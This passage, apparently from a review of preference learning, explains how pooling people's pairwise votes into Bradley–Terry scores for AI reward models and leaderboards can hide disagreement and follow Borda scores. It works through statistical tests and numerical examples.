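The condition applies only to the pooled votes, so a good fit doesn't show that people agree. If people have independent Gumbel tastes, their pooled votes satisfy the condition exactly, even though they disagree on every comparison. When each response appears in only one comparison, as is typical in data for reward models, the comparisons form no loops, so the votes cannot contradict the condition whatever people's tastes are.

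A reward model does link such comparisons, because it gives similar scores to responses that its network represents similarly. Dong and colleagues show that this has two opposing effects on the fit. If the network represents two responses identically, it must give them the same score, which loses information about real preferences. Distinguishing more responses recovers that information but also exposes the fit to more loops that no set of scores can satisfy. In their experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of AI responses, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

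### When the pooled order is still right

A developer often needs only the order of the items. A pooled model can get that order right under much weaker assumptions than it needs to predict win rates.

Suppose every group ranks the items in the same order, but the groups differ in how strongly they feel or how noisily they vote. If A ranks above B, A wins more than half of the votes against B in every group, and so in the pooled votes too. A also has a higher win rate than B against any third item in every group, because the logistic function rises with the gap in utility. If every pair receives the same number of votes, with the groups equally represented in each, averaging over the groups preserves this advantage and A collects more wins than B overall. A Bradley–Terry fit then orders the items by their total wins, so it recovers the shared order.

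The predicted win rates can still be far from the actual ones. Suppose half of the public clicks at random and the other half has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C. A then wins 69.0% of the pooled votes against B, and B wins 69.0% against C. The product rule gets the order right but predicts 83.3% for A against C. A actually gets 74.1%, because the random clickers keep every win rate below 75%.

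When some pairs get more votes than others, the fitted model can get even the order of the items wrong. Suppose one group has utilities of (6, 5, 1, 0) for A, B, C and D, and another group of the same size has (7, 6, 5, 0). Everyone ranks the items A, B, C, D, but people compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. The pooled log-odds are 2.70 for A over C, 1.83 for C over D and 5.38 for B over D, so the fitted scores put A 4.53 above D and B 5.38 above D. The model therefore ranks B first and predicts that B would win 70% of votes against A, although A would win 73% in a direct vote.

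This extreme case depends on comparisons that nobody made. Arena also collects more votes on some pairs than on others. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* analyses Arena's data and gives each vote less weight the more often its pair appears. This evens out the pairs that people have compared, but it can't supply results for pairs that nobody has compared.

Another reason a reward model lacks the guarantee is that it can't set each item's score freely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation in which all the voters prefer one particular item to another. It compares a pooled Bradley–Terry model, in which each item's score must be a weighted sum of its features, with a rule that enforces unanimous preferences directly. Only the rule is sure to rank the two items as the voters do. In the pooled model, votes about other items help to set the weights,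 and those weights can reverse the ranking.

When groups rank items differently, pooling their votes is not generally guaranteed to favour the item with the higher average utility. It still can in special cases, such as when disagreement is symmetric around the average.

### Taste or noise?

These results make it important to know whether voters differ in taste or only in noise. Votes are little help in telling which, because utility appears in the formula only multiplied by β.

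Suppose one person chooses A over B 73% of the time and another does so 95% of the time. The second person's log-odds are about three times as large. That person may care three times as much about the difference between A and B, or may care equally and vote with a β three times as high. Both explanations predict the same vote probabilities on every pair, so collecting more votes cannot distinguish them. Average utility should reflect differences in how much people care, but not differences in β.

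In the trait experiment by Carroll and colleagues, Chinese participants gave less weight than Australians to both privacy and avoiding harm. This could reflect a difference in values, but noisier answers would also lower the weights on several traits at once, and the disengaged type was more common in the Chinese sample.

Analysts can separate the strength of a person's tastes from the noise in their votes by adding an assumption. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes each person's taste by weights on several qualities of a response and requires the weights to add up to 1. If the comparisons are varied enough, a person's votes then determine both their weights and their noise. However, the requirement also treats everyone as having the same total concern, so somebody who cares deeply about every quality will look the same as somebody who cares mildly and votes carefully.

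If the data show who cast each vote, some differences in taste become visible. Changing β multiplies all of a person's log-odds by the same number. If one person's log-odds are 1 for A over B and 2 for A over C, and another's are 3 and 6, a difference in noise alone could explain this. If the second person's are −3 and 0, as in the second group above, no positive β can turn one pattern into the other. Detecting such patterns in an individual takes far more votes from that person than most studies collect, and they can't be seen in pooled data.

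The ambiguity gets worse if attention can vary from pair to pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers voters who attend closely to some comparisons and fall back on a default choice in others. If those defaults are unrestricted, any utilities can explain any set of win rates equally well, so more votes or a larger neural network would not resolve the ambiguity.

Assuming common utilities can also make a minority's taste look like poor judgement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the equivalent of β depend on a person's characteristics, and interprets zero or negative values as a lack of expertise, or even hostile voting. But if 70% of people sincerely prefer A to B and 30% sincerely prefer B, this model can describe the 30% as people who recognise that A is better and tend to vote against it.

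## How does disagreement show up in the votes?

When the data include each voter's group, the most direct way to check for disagreement is to fit a Bradley–Terry model to each group and compare these fits with the pooled one. Otherwise, analysts can only look for pooled win rates that no single set of scores reproduces. Even when voters disagree strongly, a single set of scores may fit the pooled win rates closely.

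### Fitting each group separately

Statisticians measure how well a model fits by its likelihood, L, which is the probability it gives to the votes that people actually cast. For G groups and m items, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\left[\sum_{g=1}^{G} \log L_g(\hat u_g) - \log L(\hat u)\right]$$

Here û_g are the scores that best fit group g alone, and û are the pooled scores. Λ is never negative, because the separate fits can adapt to each group, so we need to check whether it is larger than chance would produce. Each fit has m − 1 free differences between scores, so G separate fits have (G − 1)(m − 1) more than the pooled fit. If all the groups have the same utilities and the same noise, Λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (G − 1)(m − 1) degrees of freedom and averages about that number.

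The previous section pooled two equal groups with utilities (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0) for A, B and C. Two groups and three items give 2 degrees of freedom, so Λ exceeds 5.99 by chance in only 5% of samples. If each group casts 100 votes on each pair, Λ should be around 170. By a rough calculation, a dozen votes per pair, half from each group, would usually suffice to detect the difference.

A large Λ doesn't show how the groups differ. In the previous section's example, where half the voters click at random, comparing the two halves would also give a large Λ, although nobody holds an opposing view. To check for this, an analyst can fit an intermediate model that gives all groups the same utilities but lets each have its own inverse temperature, β. The analyst fixes β at 1 for one group and requires it to be zero or more for the others. This model has G − 1 more parameters than the pooled model,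 and the separate fits have another (G − 1)(m − 2). If the intermediate model fits about as well as the separate fits, differences in noise, or in how strongly the groups feel, can explain the votes. If it fits much worse, the groups want different things. With only two items, (G − 1)(m − 2) is zero, so the comparison is impossible.

The chi-squared figures hold only if the votes are independent. When the same people vote many times, Λ comes out too large even if the groups agree. One remedy is to shuffle the group labels among people, keeping each person's votes together, and see how often the shuffled data give a Λ as large as the original data did.

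In a large dataset, even a trivial difference between groups will pass the test, so it helps to look at the errors in predicted win rates for each group. In the two-group example, the pooled model's prediction for A against B is about 37 points too low for the first group and 32 points too high for the second, but only 2.6 points off for the public as a whole. These errors also roughly indicate whether noise or taste is responsible. A noisier group's win rates tend to be closer to 50% than the model predicts, while some win rates in a group with different tastes are on the opposite side of 50% from the prediction.

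### Comparing groups without the logit formula

Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group can mislead if the model's logistic formula is wrong. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) compares two groups' win rates on each pair of options and assumes almost nothing about how those rates arise.

Suppose each group casts k votes between A and B, and A wins X of them in the first group and Y in the second. The squared gap between the observed win rates, (X/k − Y/k)², is positive on average even if the groups agree, because of chance. The test corrects for this with a quantity proportional to

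$$\frac{X(X-1)}{k(k-1)} + \frac{Y(Y-1)}{k(k-1)} - \frac{2XY}{k^2}$$

If A's true win rates in the two groups are p and q, two different votes in the first group both go to A with probability p², so the first term averages p². The second term averages q² and the third −2pq, so the total averages (p − q)². The analyst adds up these totals over all compared pairs, then repeatedly shuffles the votes on each pair between the two groups to see how large the sum would be by chance.

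The formula needs at least two votes on a pair from each group, and Rastogi and colleagues prove that no test can work with one vote per pair unless it assumes some structure. For example, if each group were unanimous on every pair, but the option it preferred varied from pair to pair with no pattern, a single vote per pair from each group would look just like coin tosses. Much of the data for reward models has only one vote per pair.

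The test needs fewer votes per pair as the number of items grows, because it only has to detect a difference somewhere in the table. Researchers may therefore learn that two groups differ long before they can tell which items the groups disagree about. Rastogi and colleagues applied a version of the test to sushi rankings and found significant differences by age, gender and region.

Two groups can also have the same win rates but different tastes. Suppose half of one group ranks three items A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both groups, but everyone's middle choice is B in the first group and A in the second. Only data that link several votes to the same person can reveal this difference.

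### Loops of votes

Without group labels, analysts can still test the product rule, under which the votes "A over B, B over C, C over A" are exactly as likely as the same loop in reverse. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, repeatedly pick a loop of votes in the data and reverse it. This creates datasets that a true Bradley–Terry public could just as easily have produced. If the real data fit the model much worse than these datasets do, the model is wrong.

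Such tests are far less sensitive than a comparison of labelled groups. In the two-group example, they would need roughly 730 votes per pair for an 80% chance of detecting the failure of the product rule, compared with about a dozen with labels.

Disagreement between groups can produce a majority cycle, in which most votes favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single Bradley–Terry model can produce this pattern, but it can arise when each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model exactly. For example, it occurs with three groups of equal size whose utilities for A, B and C are (2, 0, −2), (−2, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 2).

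| | First group | Second group | Third group | Pooled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88.1% | 1.8% | 88.1% | 59.3% |
| B over C | 88.1% | 88.1% | 1.8% | 59.3% |
| C over A | 1.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 59.3% |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although nobody has circular preferences. Each item wins 59.3% of votes against one rival and 40.7% against the other, so the pooled model gives all three the same score if each pair gets the same number of votes. It then predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, as it would if voters had no preference among the items.

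A method called the combinatorial Hodge decomposition measures how much of a set of votes is cyclic. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, build a statistical model on it. Write ℓ_AB for the log-odds of A beating B, with ℓ_AA equal to zero. If there are votes on every pair, and every pair counts equally, each item gets a score equal to its average log-odds over all m items, and the split is

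$$s_A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \ell_{Aj}, \qquad \ell_{AB} = \underbrace{(s_A - s_B)}_{\text{ranking part}} + \underbrace{c_{AB}}_{\text{cyclic part}}$$

The ranking part satisfies the product rule around every loop. The cyclic part adds up to zero for each item, so it gives no item an overall advantage. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares over all pairs add up to the sum of squares of the log-odds. The cyclic part's share of that total is a natural measure of how badly a single ranking fits.

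In the three-group example, every score is zero and the whole pattern is cyclic. In the two-group example, the pooled log-odds are −0.45 for A over B, 1.67 for B over C and −0.80 for C over A. They add up to 0.42, so the cyclic part is 0.14 on each pair, which accounts for only 1.6% of the sum of the squared log-odds. The two groups still disagree sharply about A and B, so a small cyclic part is not evidence of agreement.

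Chance also produces cycles. If three items are equally popular, the direction of each pairwise majority is random, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A count of cycles among closely matched AI models would include many that arose by chance. The Hodge split has the same weakness, because with m models the ranking part has m − 1 free numbers and the cyclic part has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2. With 20 models, these are 19 and 171, so about 90% of pure noise would end up in the cyclic part. Okahara and colleagues deal with this by shrinking the cyclic part towards zero unless the votes clearly support it.

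Even a well-established cycle doesn't prove that the public contains different groups. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, point to games in which players need several skills or strategies. Different kinds of prompt could have the same effect on a leaderboard. If the three columns of the table above stood for coding, writing and advice, voters could agree completely on each kind of prompt, and pooling their votes could still produce a cycle.

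### What hides disagreement

A Bradley–Terry model always fits votes between only two items, because some gap between their scores will match any win rate. A 60–40 split could come from a public that shares one view but votes noisily, or from two groups with firm and opposite views. A developer who only compares an old version of a product with a new one therefore can't find a misfit, however divided the users are.

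Opposing preferences can also cancel out when votes are pooled. Suppose half of the public has certain utilities for ten items and the other half has the same utilities with the signs reversed. If the first half chooses A over B 88% of the time, the second half does so 12% of the time. Every pooled win rate is then exactly 50%, and the pooled model fits perfectly with ten equal scores. Group labels would reveal the disagreement only if they matched the actual division. If both camps were equally common among young and old people, a comparison by age would show no difference.

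### What can look like disagreement

Groups with identical tastes can produce different majorities because they often see different items or prompts. Suppose everyone agrees that model A gives the better answer to 70% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts. If younger people ask about code 80% of the time and older people 20% of the time, and everyone's other prompts are about writing, A wins 64% of the younger group's votes and 46% of the older group's. The analyst has to compare the groups on the same kinds of prompt or reweight their votes to the same mix.

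Differences in the pairs that people see are harmless if one Bradley–Terry model describes everyone's votes. If it doesn't, they can make samples with the same mix of preferences appear to disagree. Suppose two random samples come from the three-group public above. One sample votes only on A against B and B against C, so its scores put A first and C last. The other votes only on B against C and C against A, so its scores put B first and A last. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that Arena's scores assume the site samples its comparisons without bias.

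Ties can distort a comparison too. Suppose two groups prefer A to B by two to one when they pick a winner, but the first group calls 40% of comparisons a tie and the second calls 10% a tie. If the analyst counts a tie as half a win for each side, A's win rate is 60% in the first group and 65% in the second. If the analyst drops the ties, the rate is 67% in both. In the Arena log from 2023 and 2024, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports ties in 44% of votes between versions of the same model and in 35% of votes between unrelated models. The paper also estimates how decisive votes between versions are relative to what their scores predict, and this estimate falls from 1.37 to 1.19 if ties count as half wins.

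Display order matters if some people pick whichever response comes first. Suppose this habit decides 10% of votes, and responses A and B are otherwise equally popular. A group that always sees A first will choose it 55% of the time, and a group that always sees it second will choose it 45% of the time. Randomising the order removes this gap. Question format can also have an effect. Rastogi and colleagues found that people's direct comparisons differed significantly from comparisons inferred from their numerical ratings, so an analyst shouldn't compare one group's votes with another group's ratings.

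The logistic curve may be the wrong shape. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) replaces it with a curve learned from the data, which only has to rise with the gap between scores. If this removes the misfit, the curve's shape may have been the only problem, but a flexible curve can also fit votes that reflect real disagreement, as it would in the two-group example.

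### Asking people twice

The best way to separate noise from taste is to ask the same people about the same pair twice. Let P be A's overall win rate and V the variance, across people, in the chance that a person picks A. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{chance that two different people agree} &= P^2 + (1-P)^2 \\
\text{chance that a person agrees with themselves} &= P^2 + (1-P)^2 + 2V
\end{aligned}$$

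If everyone had the same tastes and the same noise, V would be zero, and a person asked twice would give the same answer no more often than two strangers would. In the three-group public, two strangers would agree about A and B 51.7% of the time, while someone asked twice would give the same answer 84.8% of the time. Comparing these rates requires no group labels and only two votes per person, as long as many people take part.

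V is also positive if people differ only in how carefully they vote. Counting the people who pick the less popular item, B, both times can rule this out. If nobody preferred B, each person would pick it at most half the time, so two votes for B would be no more likely than a vote for A followed by one for B. The share of people who chose B twice could then be at most half the share who switched, because people can switch in either order. In the three-group public, 33% would choose B twice and only 15% would switch, so many people must prefer B.

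When someone votes twice on the same pair of responses, the votes have to be far enough apart that the person doesn't just remember their first answer. The order of the responses should also vary, because otherwise someone who always picks the one on the left would seem to have firm preferences. Even with these precautions, a mood that lasts through both votes will be counted as a preference.

### What the tests have found in AI data

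A single score per model fits votes on Arena fairly well for small sets of models, but less well for larger ones. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, estimated scores from half of the votes and measured the errors on the other half, repeating this with many random splits. They began with the five models that had the most votes and worked up to 21. If votes followed the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single score, the errors would exceed the test's threshold 5% of the time. For the smallest sets, they exceeded it in about 10% of the splits. Sets of around nine models still fitted well, but with 21 models the errors exceeded the threshold in about 60% of the splits.

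This result doesn't show that voters have different tastes. The test treated "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons, so a preference for whichever response was shown first would count as a misfit. Larger sets also contain more pairs of related models.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* traces part of the misfit to those related models. For each pair of models in 1.8 million Arena votes, the researchers compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. Under the product rule, the direct log-odds should rise by 1 for each rise of 1 in the implied log-odds. They rose by 0.99 for unrelated models but by 1.28 for versions of the same model. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

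Giving each model a single score fit the votes worse than a version with three extra parameters for related models (likelihood-ratio statistic 177.6, 3 degrees of freedom). Correcting for excess variation in the votes lowered the statistic to 104, still far beyond what chance could explain. The effect of relatedness also remained when the researchers gave every pair the same mix of prompts. But about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so adjusting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard (rank correlation 0.9999).

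Differences in taste could produce this pattern. Suppose everyone rates a company's new model 1 point above its old one. Half of the public likes the company's style and rates both models 3 points higher, while the other half dislikes it and rates both 3 points lower. The new model then wins 73% of direct votes against the old one. Against another company's model that everyone rates at 0, the old model wins 50% of votes and the new one 55%. Because of the split over style, those results imply that the new model would win only 55% of votes against the old one. However, the researchers note that Arena's data can't distinguish this explanation from one in which every voter finds similar answers easier to compare.

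In PRISM, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Their ratings of two versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Either some people like a whole family of models more than others do, or the family does better on some prompts than on others. Only one person rated the answers to each prompt, so here too the ratings don't distinguish between the two explanations.

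Majority cycles appear to be rare or weak on Arena. The researchers fitted a statistical model that allows cycles and tested it on held-out votes. Allowing cycles improved its predictions by no more than about 0.02%, and made them worse for pairs of AI models that weren't in its training data. This is probably because most Arena voters want a more capable model, and averaging over many prompts smooths out specialised strengths. Rules that deeply divide people could produce more cycles.

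The clearest evidence of differing preferences comes from studies that recorded who voted. In the trait experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the privacy-centred type put privacy well above avoiding harm, and the safety-conscious type did the reverse. A difference in noise cannot explain this reversal.

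## What does a single fitted score measure when people disagree?

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled votes gives each item one score, even when voters' tastes differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank items by Borda score, or average win rate. When tastes differ, the score can't be the item's utility, because the item has no single utility.

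Their theorem covers any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a vote but that the model doesn't receive, such as the voter's identity or the instructions the voter followed. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of work that combines machine learning with voting theory, An and Du (2026) point out that developers can therefore end up using a particular voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral.

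### Why the fit follows the Borda score

The theorem assumes that every pair gets the same number of votes, that there are enough votes to eliminate sampling noise, and that the fit can set each item's score freely. Here p_AJ is A's win rate against another item J in the pooled votes, and σ is the logistic function.

Consider what happens to the log-likelihood if A's score goes up slightly. Each vote that A won against J becomes more probable, at a rate of 1 − σ(s_A − s_J). Each vote that A lost becomes less probable, at a rate of σ(s_A − s_J). A won a share p_AJ of these votes, so the net effect per vote is

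$$p_{AJ}\,[1 - \sigma(s_A - s_J)] - (1 - p_{AJ})\,\sigma(s_A - s_J) = p_{AJ} - \sigma(s_A - s_J)$$

At the best-fitting scores, no small change improves the fit, so these effects add up to zero over all of A's opponents:

$$\sum_{J \neq A} \sigma(s_A - s_J) = \sum_{J \neq A} p_{AJ}$$

The left side is the sum of A's predicted win rates, and the right side is the sum of its actual win rates. Dividing the right side by the number of opponents gives A's Borda score.

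If the fit gives A a higher score than B, the model predicts that A wins more often than B against any third item, because the logistic function rises with the gap in scores. It also predicts that A wins more than half of the votes between the two. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and since the predicted totals equal the actual ones, A's Borda score is higher too. If A and B have equal scores, their Borda scores are equal by the same argument, so the two orders match completely. A standard penalty on extreme scores doesn't change this, because it only adds a term to the left side that also rises with s_A.

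The proof holds however people vote, so the fit follows the Borda score even when they disagree, vote carelessly or have circular preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people vote consistently, an item's Borda score is also the average of its percentile on each person's own list. Somebody who ranks an item above three-quarters of the others contributes 75%, whether they love it or only slightly prefer it. Strong feelings therefore count for less than they would in average utility.

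They checked the theorem in a simulation whose items were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone's utility for an item below 0.8 was the number itself. For items of 0.8 or more, half of the public had a utility of twice the number and the other half had a utility of zero. The average utility of every item was therefore the number itself, so items close to 1 had the highest average. But half of the public ranked all the items from 0.8 upwards last, so the Borda score fell from about 0.9 just below 0.8 to about 0.45 just above it. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda score, including the drop.

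### When the majority's choice comes second

Suppose an assistant could answer questions about home remedies in three ways. A gives no warning, B adds a one-line warning, and C adds a long one. Sixty per cent of people want as little warning as possible, so they rank the options A, B, C. The other 40% want a warning but prefer a short one, so they rank them B, C, A. Everyone votes according to their ranking, and each pair gets the same number of votes.

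| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no warning) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| B (short warning) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| C (long warning) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −0.93 |

A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both rivals with 60% of the vote. But B has the highest Borda score and so the highest fitted score. The model predicts that B would win 58% of votes against A, when it actually wins 40%. If the developer drops C, only the votes between A and B remain, and A leads by 60% to 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

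In a public divided like this, A needs more than a simple majority to come first. If a share q of people rank A, B, C and the rest rank B, C, A, then A's Borda score is q and B's is 1 − q/2, so A leads only if q is above two-thirds. The threshold rises as the list grows. If there were eight long warnings instead of one, all ranked below B by everyone and above A by the minority, A would need support from more than 90% of people.

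The dispute over whether C should affect the choice between A and B goes back to the French scholars Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in the 1780s (Ambuehl and Bernheim, *Interpreting the Will of the People*, 2021). Condorcet objected that Borda's method uses votes about a third candidate to decide between two others. Borda defended his method by treating ranks as evidence of strength of feeling. He argued that if we know only how a voter ranks three candidates, we have no reason to think the middle one is closer to the top than to the bottom, so we should assume the gaps are equal.

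On Borda's view, the 40% who rank A below even the long warning mind a missing warning more than the other 60% mind a short one. That inference would be reasonable if most people found C terrible, but C is much the same as B, only longer. Someone who cares only slightly about having a warning would also rank B and C above A, so C's place between B and A is weak evidence of how much the 40% dislike A.

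*Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes a weaker form of IIA that the Borda count satisfies. This form lets the choice between two items depend on which one each person prefers and how many other items they place between the two. In the warning example, the 40% place C between B and A, while the 60% place nothing between A and B. Removing C changes the count for the 40%, so the weaker condition allows the winner to change.

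Many people seem comfortable with this kind of reasoning. Ambuehl and Bernheim asked participants to choose for groups of five after seeing how each member ranked the options. Some decisions assigned work tasks, and others sent a donation to a Swiss political party. Few participants followed the majority. Most behaved as if they gave points for each rank, and more than 60% favoured compromise more strongly than Borda's points do, by giving extra weight to avoiding people's last choices.

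The researchers also removed an option that participants had not chosen. Participants kept their original choice if the removed option still appeared in the rankings. Their choices often changed if it was removed from the rankings too, apparently because they had used it to judge how strongly people felt about the other options. People in general-population samples from the United States and Sweden combined rankings in similar ways.

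These results support Borda's approach when the options are fixed and deliberately chosen. They give less support to a leaderboard, where companies choose which items to enter. In the warning example, anyone who wanted B to win could add C to produce that result.

### The list of items and the mix of comparisons

When people disagree, the pooled order of two items, A and B, can depend on which other items they are compared with, because A may do better than B against some items and worse against others. If everyone had the same utilities and the Bradley–Terry model held, the choice of comparisons could not reverse the order.

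Near-duplicate options can change the winner because they count the same opponent several times. Suppose support for A in the warning example grows to 70%. A then has a Borda score of 0.70, and B has 0.65. The developer now adds a slightly reworded copy of the long warning, which is the least popular option, and voters divide evenly between the two versions. A still wins 70% of votes against each opponent, so its score stays at 0.70. But B now has two opponents that it always beats, so its score rises to 0.77 and it overtakes A.

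A method is robust to clones if adding a near-copy of an item barely affects the ranking of the others. The pooled model can come closer to this if the analyst gives each copy a smaller weight. With two long warnings, each would get a weight of a half, and the analyst would weight each vote by multiplying the weights of its two items. A vote between A and B would count fully, a vote between A and either long warning would count half, and a vote between the two long warnings would count a quarter. For exact copies, this gives A, B and the long warnings the same scores as before the developer added the duplicate.

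Someone still has to decide which items are copies. Wording alone doesn't settle this, because two responses can share nearly all their words but differ in the one fact that matters, or share no words and give the same advice. The weights also work less well if one copy is clearly worse than the other. If an analyst treats the short and long warnings as copies in the original public, divided 60 to 40, and gives each a weight of a half, B still comes out slightly ahead of A because B wins every vote against C.

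The mix of comparisons has a similar effect. Suppose a developer picks the two items for each comparison at random and independently, and picks item J with probability π_J. Common items then appear in more comparisons. The proof still works if each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears, so the fitted scores follow a weighted Borda score:

$$B_\pi(A) = \sum_J \pi_J\, p_{AJ}, \qquad \text{with } p_{AA} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

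This is A's chance of beating an opponent picked in the same way, if A's chance against itself counts as a half. In the original warning example, the weighted scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
B_\pi(A) &= 0.5\,\pi_A + 0.6\,\pi_B + 0.6\,\pi_C \\
B_\pi(B) &= 0.4\,\pi_A + 0.5\,\pi_B + 1.0\,\pi_C
\end{aligned}$$

A comes first if C makes up less than a fifth of the responses, and B comes first if C makes up more.

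This matters for reward models because developers often have an AI model write the responses that people compare. If a new version of that model writes fewer long warnings, the votes can favour a different kind of answer even though nobody's preferences have changed.

*Aggregation* extends the argument to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an AI system on human comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the counterpart of an item's score is how much more likely a response becomes after training. The chapter's derivation supports the claim that responses with higher weighted Borda scores get larger increases, but not the chapter's stronger claim that the increase is proportional to the score.

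An organiser can also favour closely matched pairs, where each vote is more useful for deciding which item is ahead. In the warning example, the organiser would collect extra votes on A against B. Once that pair has more than twice as many votes as each of the other two, A moves into first place. If an analyst then gives each pair equal weight, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* does with Arena's votes, B returns to the top. Equal weights make the result easier to interpret because it no longer depends on the organiser's schedule, but they also restore C's full influence on the choice between A and B.

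If different people judge different pairs, the pooled votes can misrepresent what people prefer. *Aggregation* warns that the Borda score then depends on who judges which items. Suppose a labelling company has two teams. Everyone on the first ranks A, B, C, and everyone on the second ranks B, C, A. The first team judges A against B, and the second judges the other two pairs. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 100% of the votes. The pooled model gives all three the same score, although nobody's preferences are circular and there would be no majority cycle if everyone judged every pair.

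### Whose votes count, and how often

People who vote more often can change which item comes first. In the warning example, 60% of people rank A first. If each of them casts 1.5 times as many votes as each of the others, they supply 69% of the votes. That is above the two-thirds A needs, so A replaces B at the top.

The same thing happens with countries and other groups. A pooled win rate is the average of the groups' win rates, weighted by how many votes each group casts. If every group spreads its votes evenly over the pairs, the pooled Borda score is the same weighted average of the groups' Borda scores. An analyst can therefore change the ranking by changing the weights. Here is an invented example with three countries and three options:

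| Country | Share of votes | Share of population | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second | 30% | 70% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Third | 10% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| All, weighted by votes | | | **0.60** | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| All, weighted by population | | | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0.50 |
| All, with equal weight per country | | | 0.47 | 0.47 | **0.57** |

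Each option comes first under one of the weightings. Weighting by votes gives the most influence to the people who use the site most. Weighting by population gives every person equal influence, provided that voters in each country resemble its other residents. Equal weights give every country the same influence, so a person in a small country has more influence than a person in a large one.

A survey's design can easily determine how much influence each group has on the fitted score. The YouGov survey by Zhang and colleagues took equal samples from five countries, which is a sensible way to compare them. But if an analyst pooled the samples without further weighting, India would get a fifth of the influence, while weighting by population would give it about two-thirds.

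Weights also affect precision. In the example above, the second country supplies 30% of the votes but gets 70% of the weight, so chance variation in its votes has more effect on the result. If votes vary about equally in each country, the margin of error is about a third wider than it would be with the same number of votes drawn in proportion to the countries' populations. Margins calculated without accounting for the weights will be too narrow.

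Groups can also disagree because they received different instructions, rather than because they are different kinds of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half of the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and the other half recorded which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and another on the whole dataset, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an AI model into giving a harmful response.

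| Votes used for training | Harmful response scored above the safe one | Agreement with people's helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was nearly as good as the first at judging helpfulness, but it still scored the harmful response higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. Neither the helpfulness raters nor the harmlessness raters had accepted that trade-off. It came from pooling equal numbers of their votes, and a different mix would probably have produced a different one.

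### Policies with several features

The questionnaire in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* is a conjoint survey, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. To measure how much each feature matters, many researchers report the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* introduced in 2014. The AMCE is how much changing one feature changes an option's chance of being chosen, averaged over the option's other features, the options it could be paired with, and the people choosing.

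Because the researchers assign features at random, they can estimate the AMCE without a model of how people choose. They compare how often people pick options with the feature to how often they pick options without it. When every combination of features is equally likely, the AMCE is in effect the gap between the average Borda scores of these two sets of options. It therefore behaves much like a pooled score.

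Suppose a company is considering one rule on whether an assistant gives medical advice and another on whether it stores people's chats. Sixty percent of the public care mostly about stored chats, but slightly prefer an assistant that doesn't give medical advice. The other 40% care mostly about getting medical advice, and also prefer an assistant that deletes their chats.

| Policy | Rank in the 60% group | Rank in the 40% group |
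|---|---|---|
| Deletes chats, no medical advice | 1 | 3 |
| Deletes chats, gives medical advice | 2 | 1 |
| Stores chats, no medical advice | 3 | 4 |
| Stores chats, gives medical advice | 4 | 2 |

If the rule on chats stays the same, 60% of people prefer no medical advice. Suppose instead that each policy is compared with a randomly chosen one, and that two identical policies count as a tie. Policies with medical advice then win 37.5% of choices in the larger group and 75% in the smaller one, which is 52.5% overall. Policies without it win 62.5% and 25%, which is 47.5% overall. The AMCE of medical advice is therefore +5 percentage points, although most people prefer not to have it.

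Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, proved that this kind of reversal can happen even when every respondent is rational. They criticise political scientists for treating the AMCE as a sign of what the majority wants. They also describe when the AMCE and the majority preference must agree, and show how to calculate limits on how many people prefer a feature.

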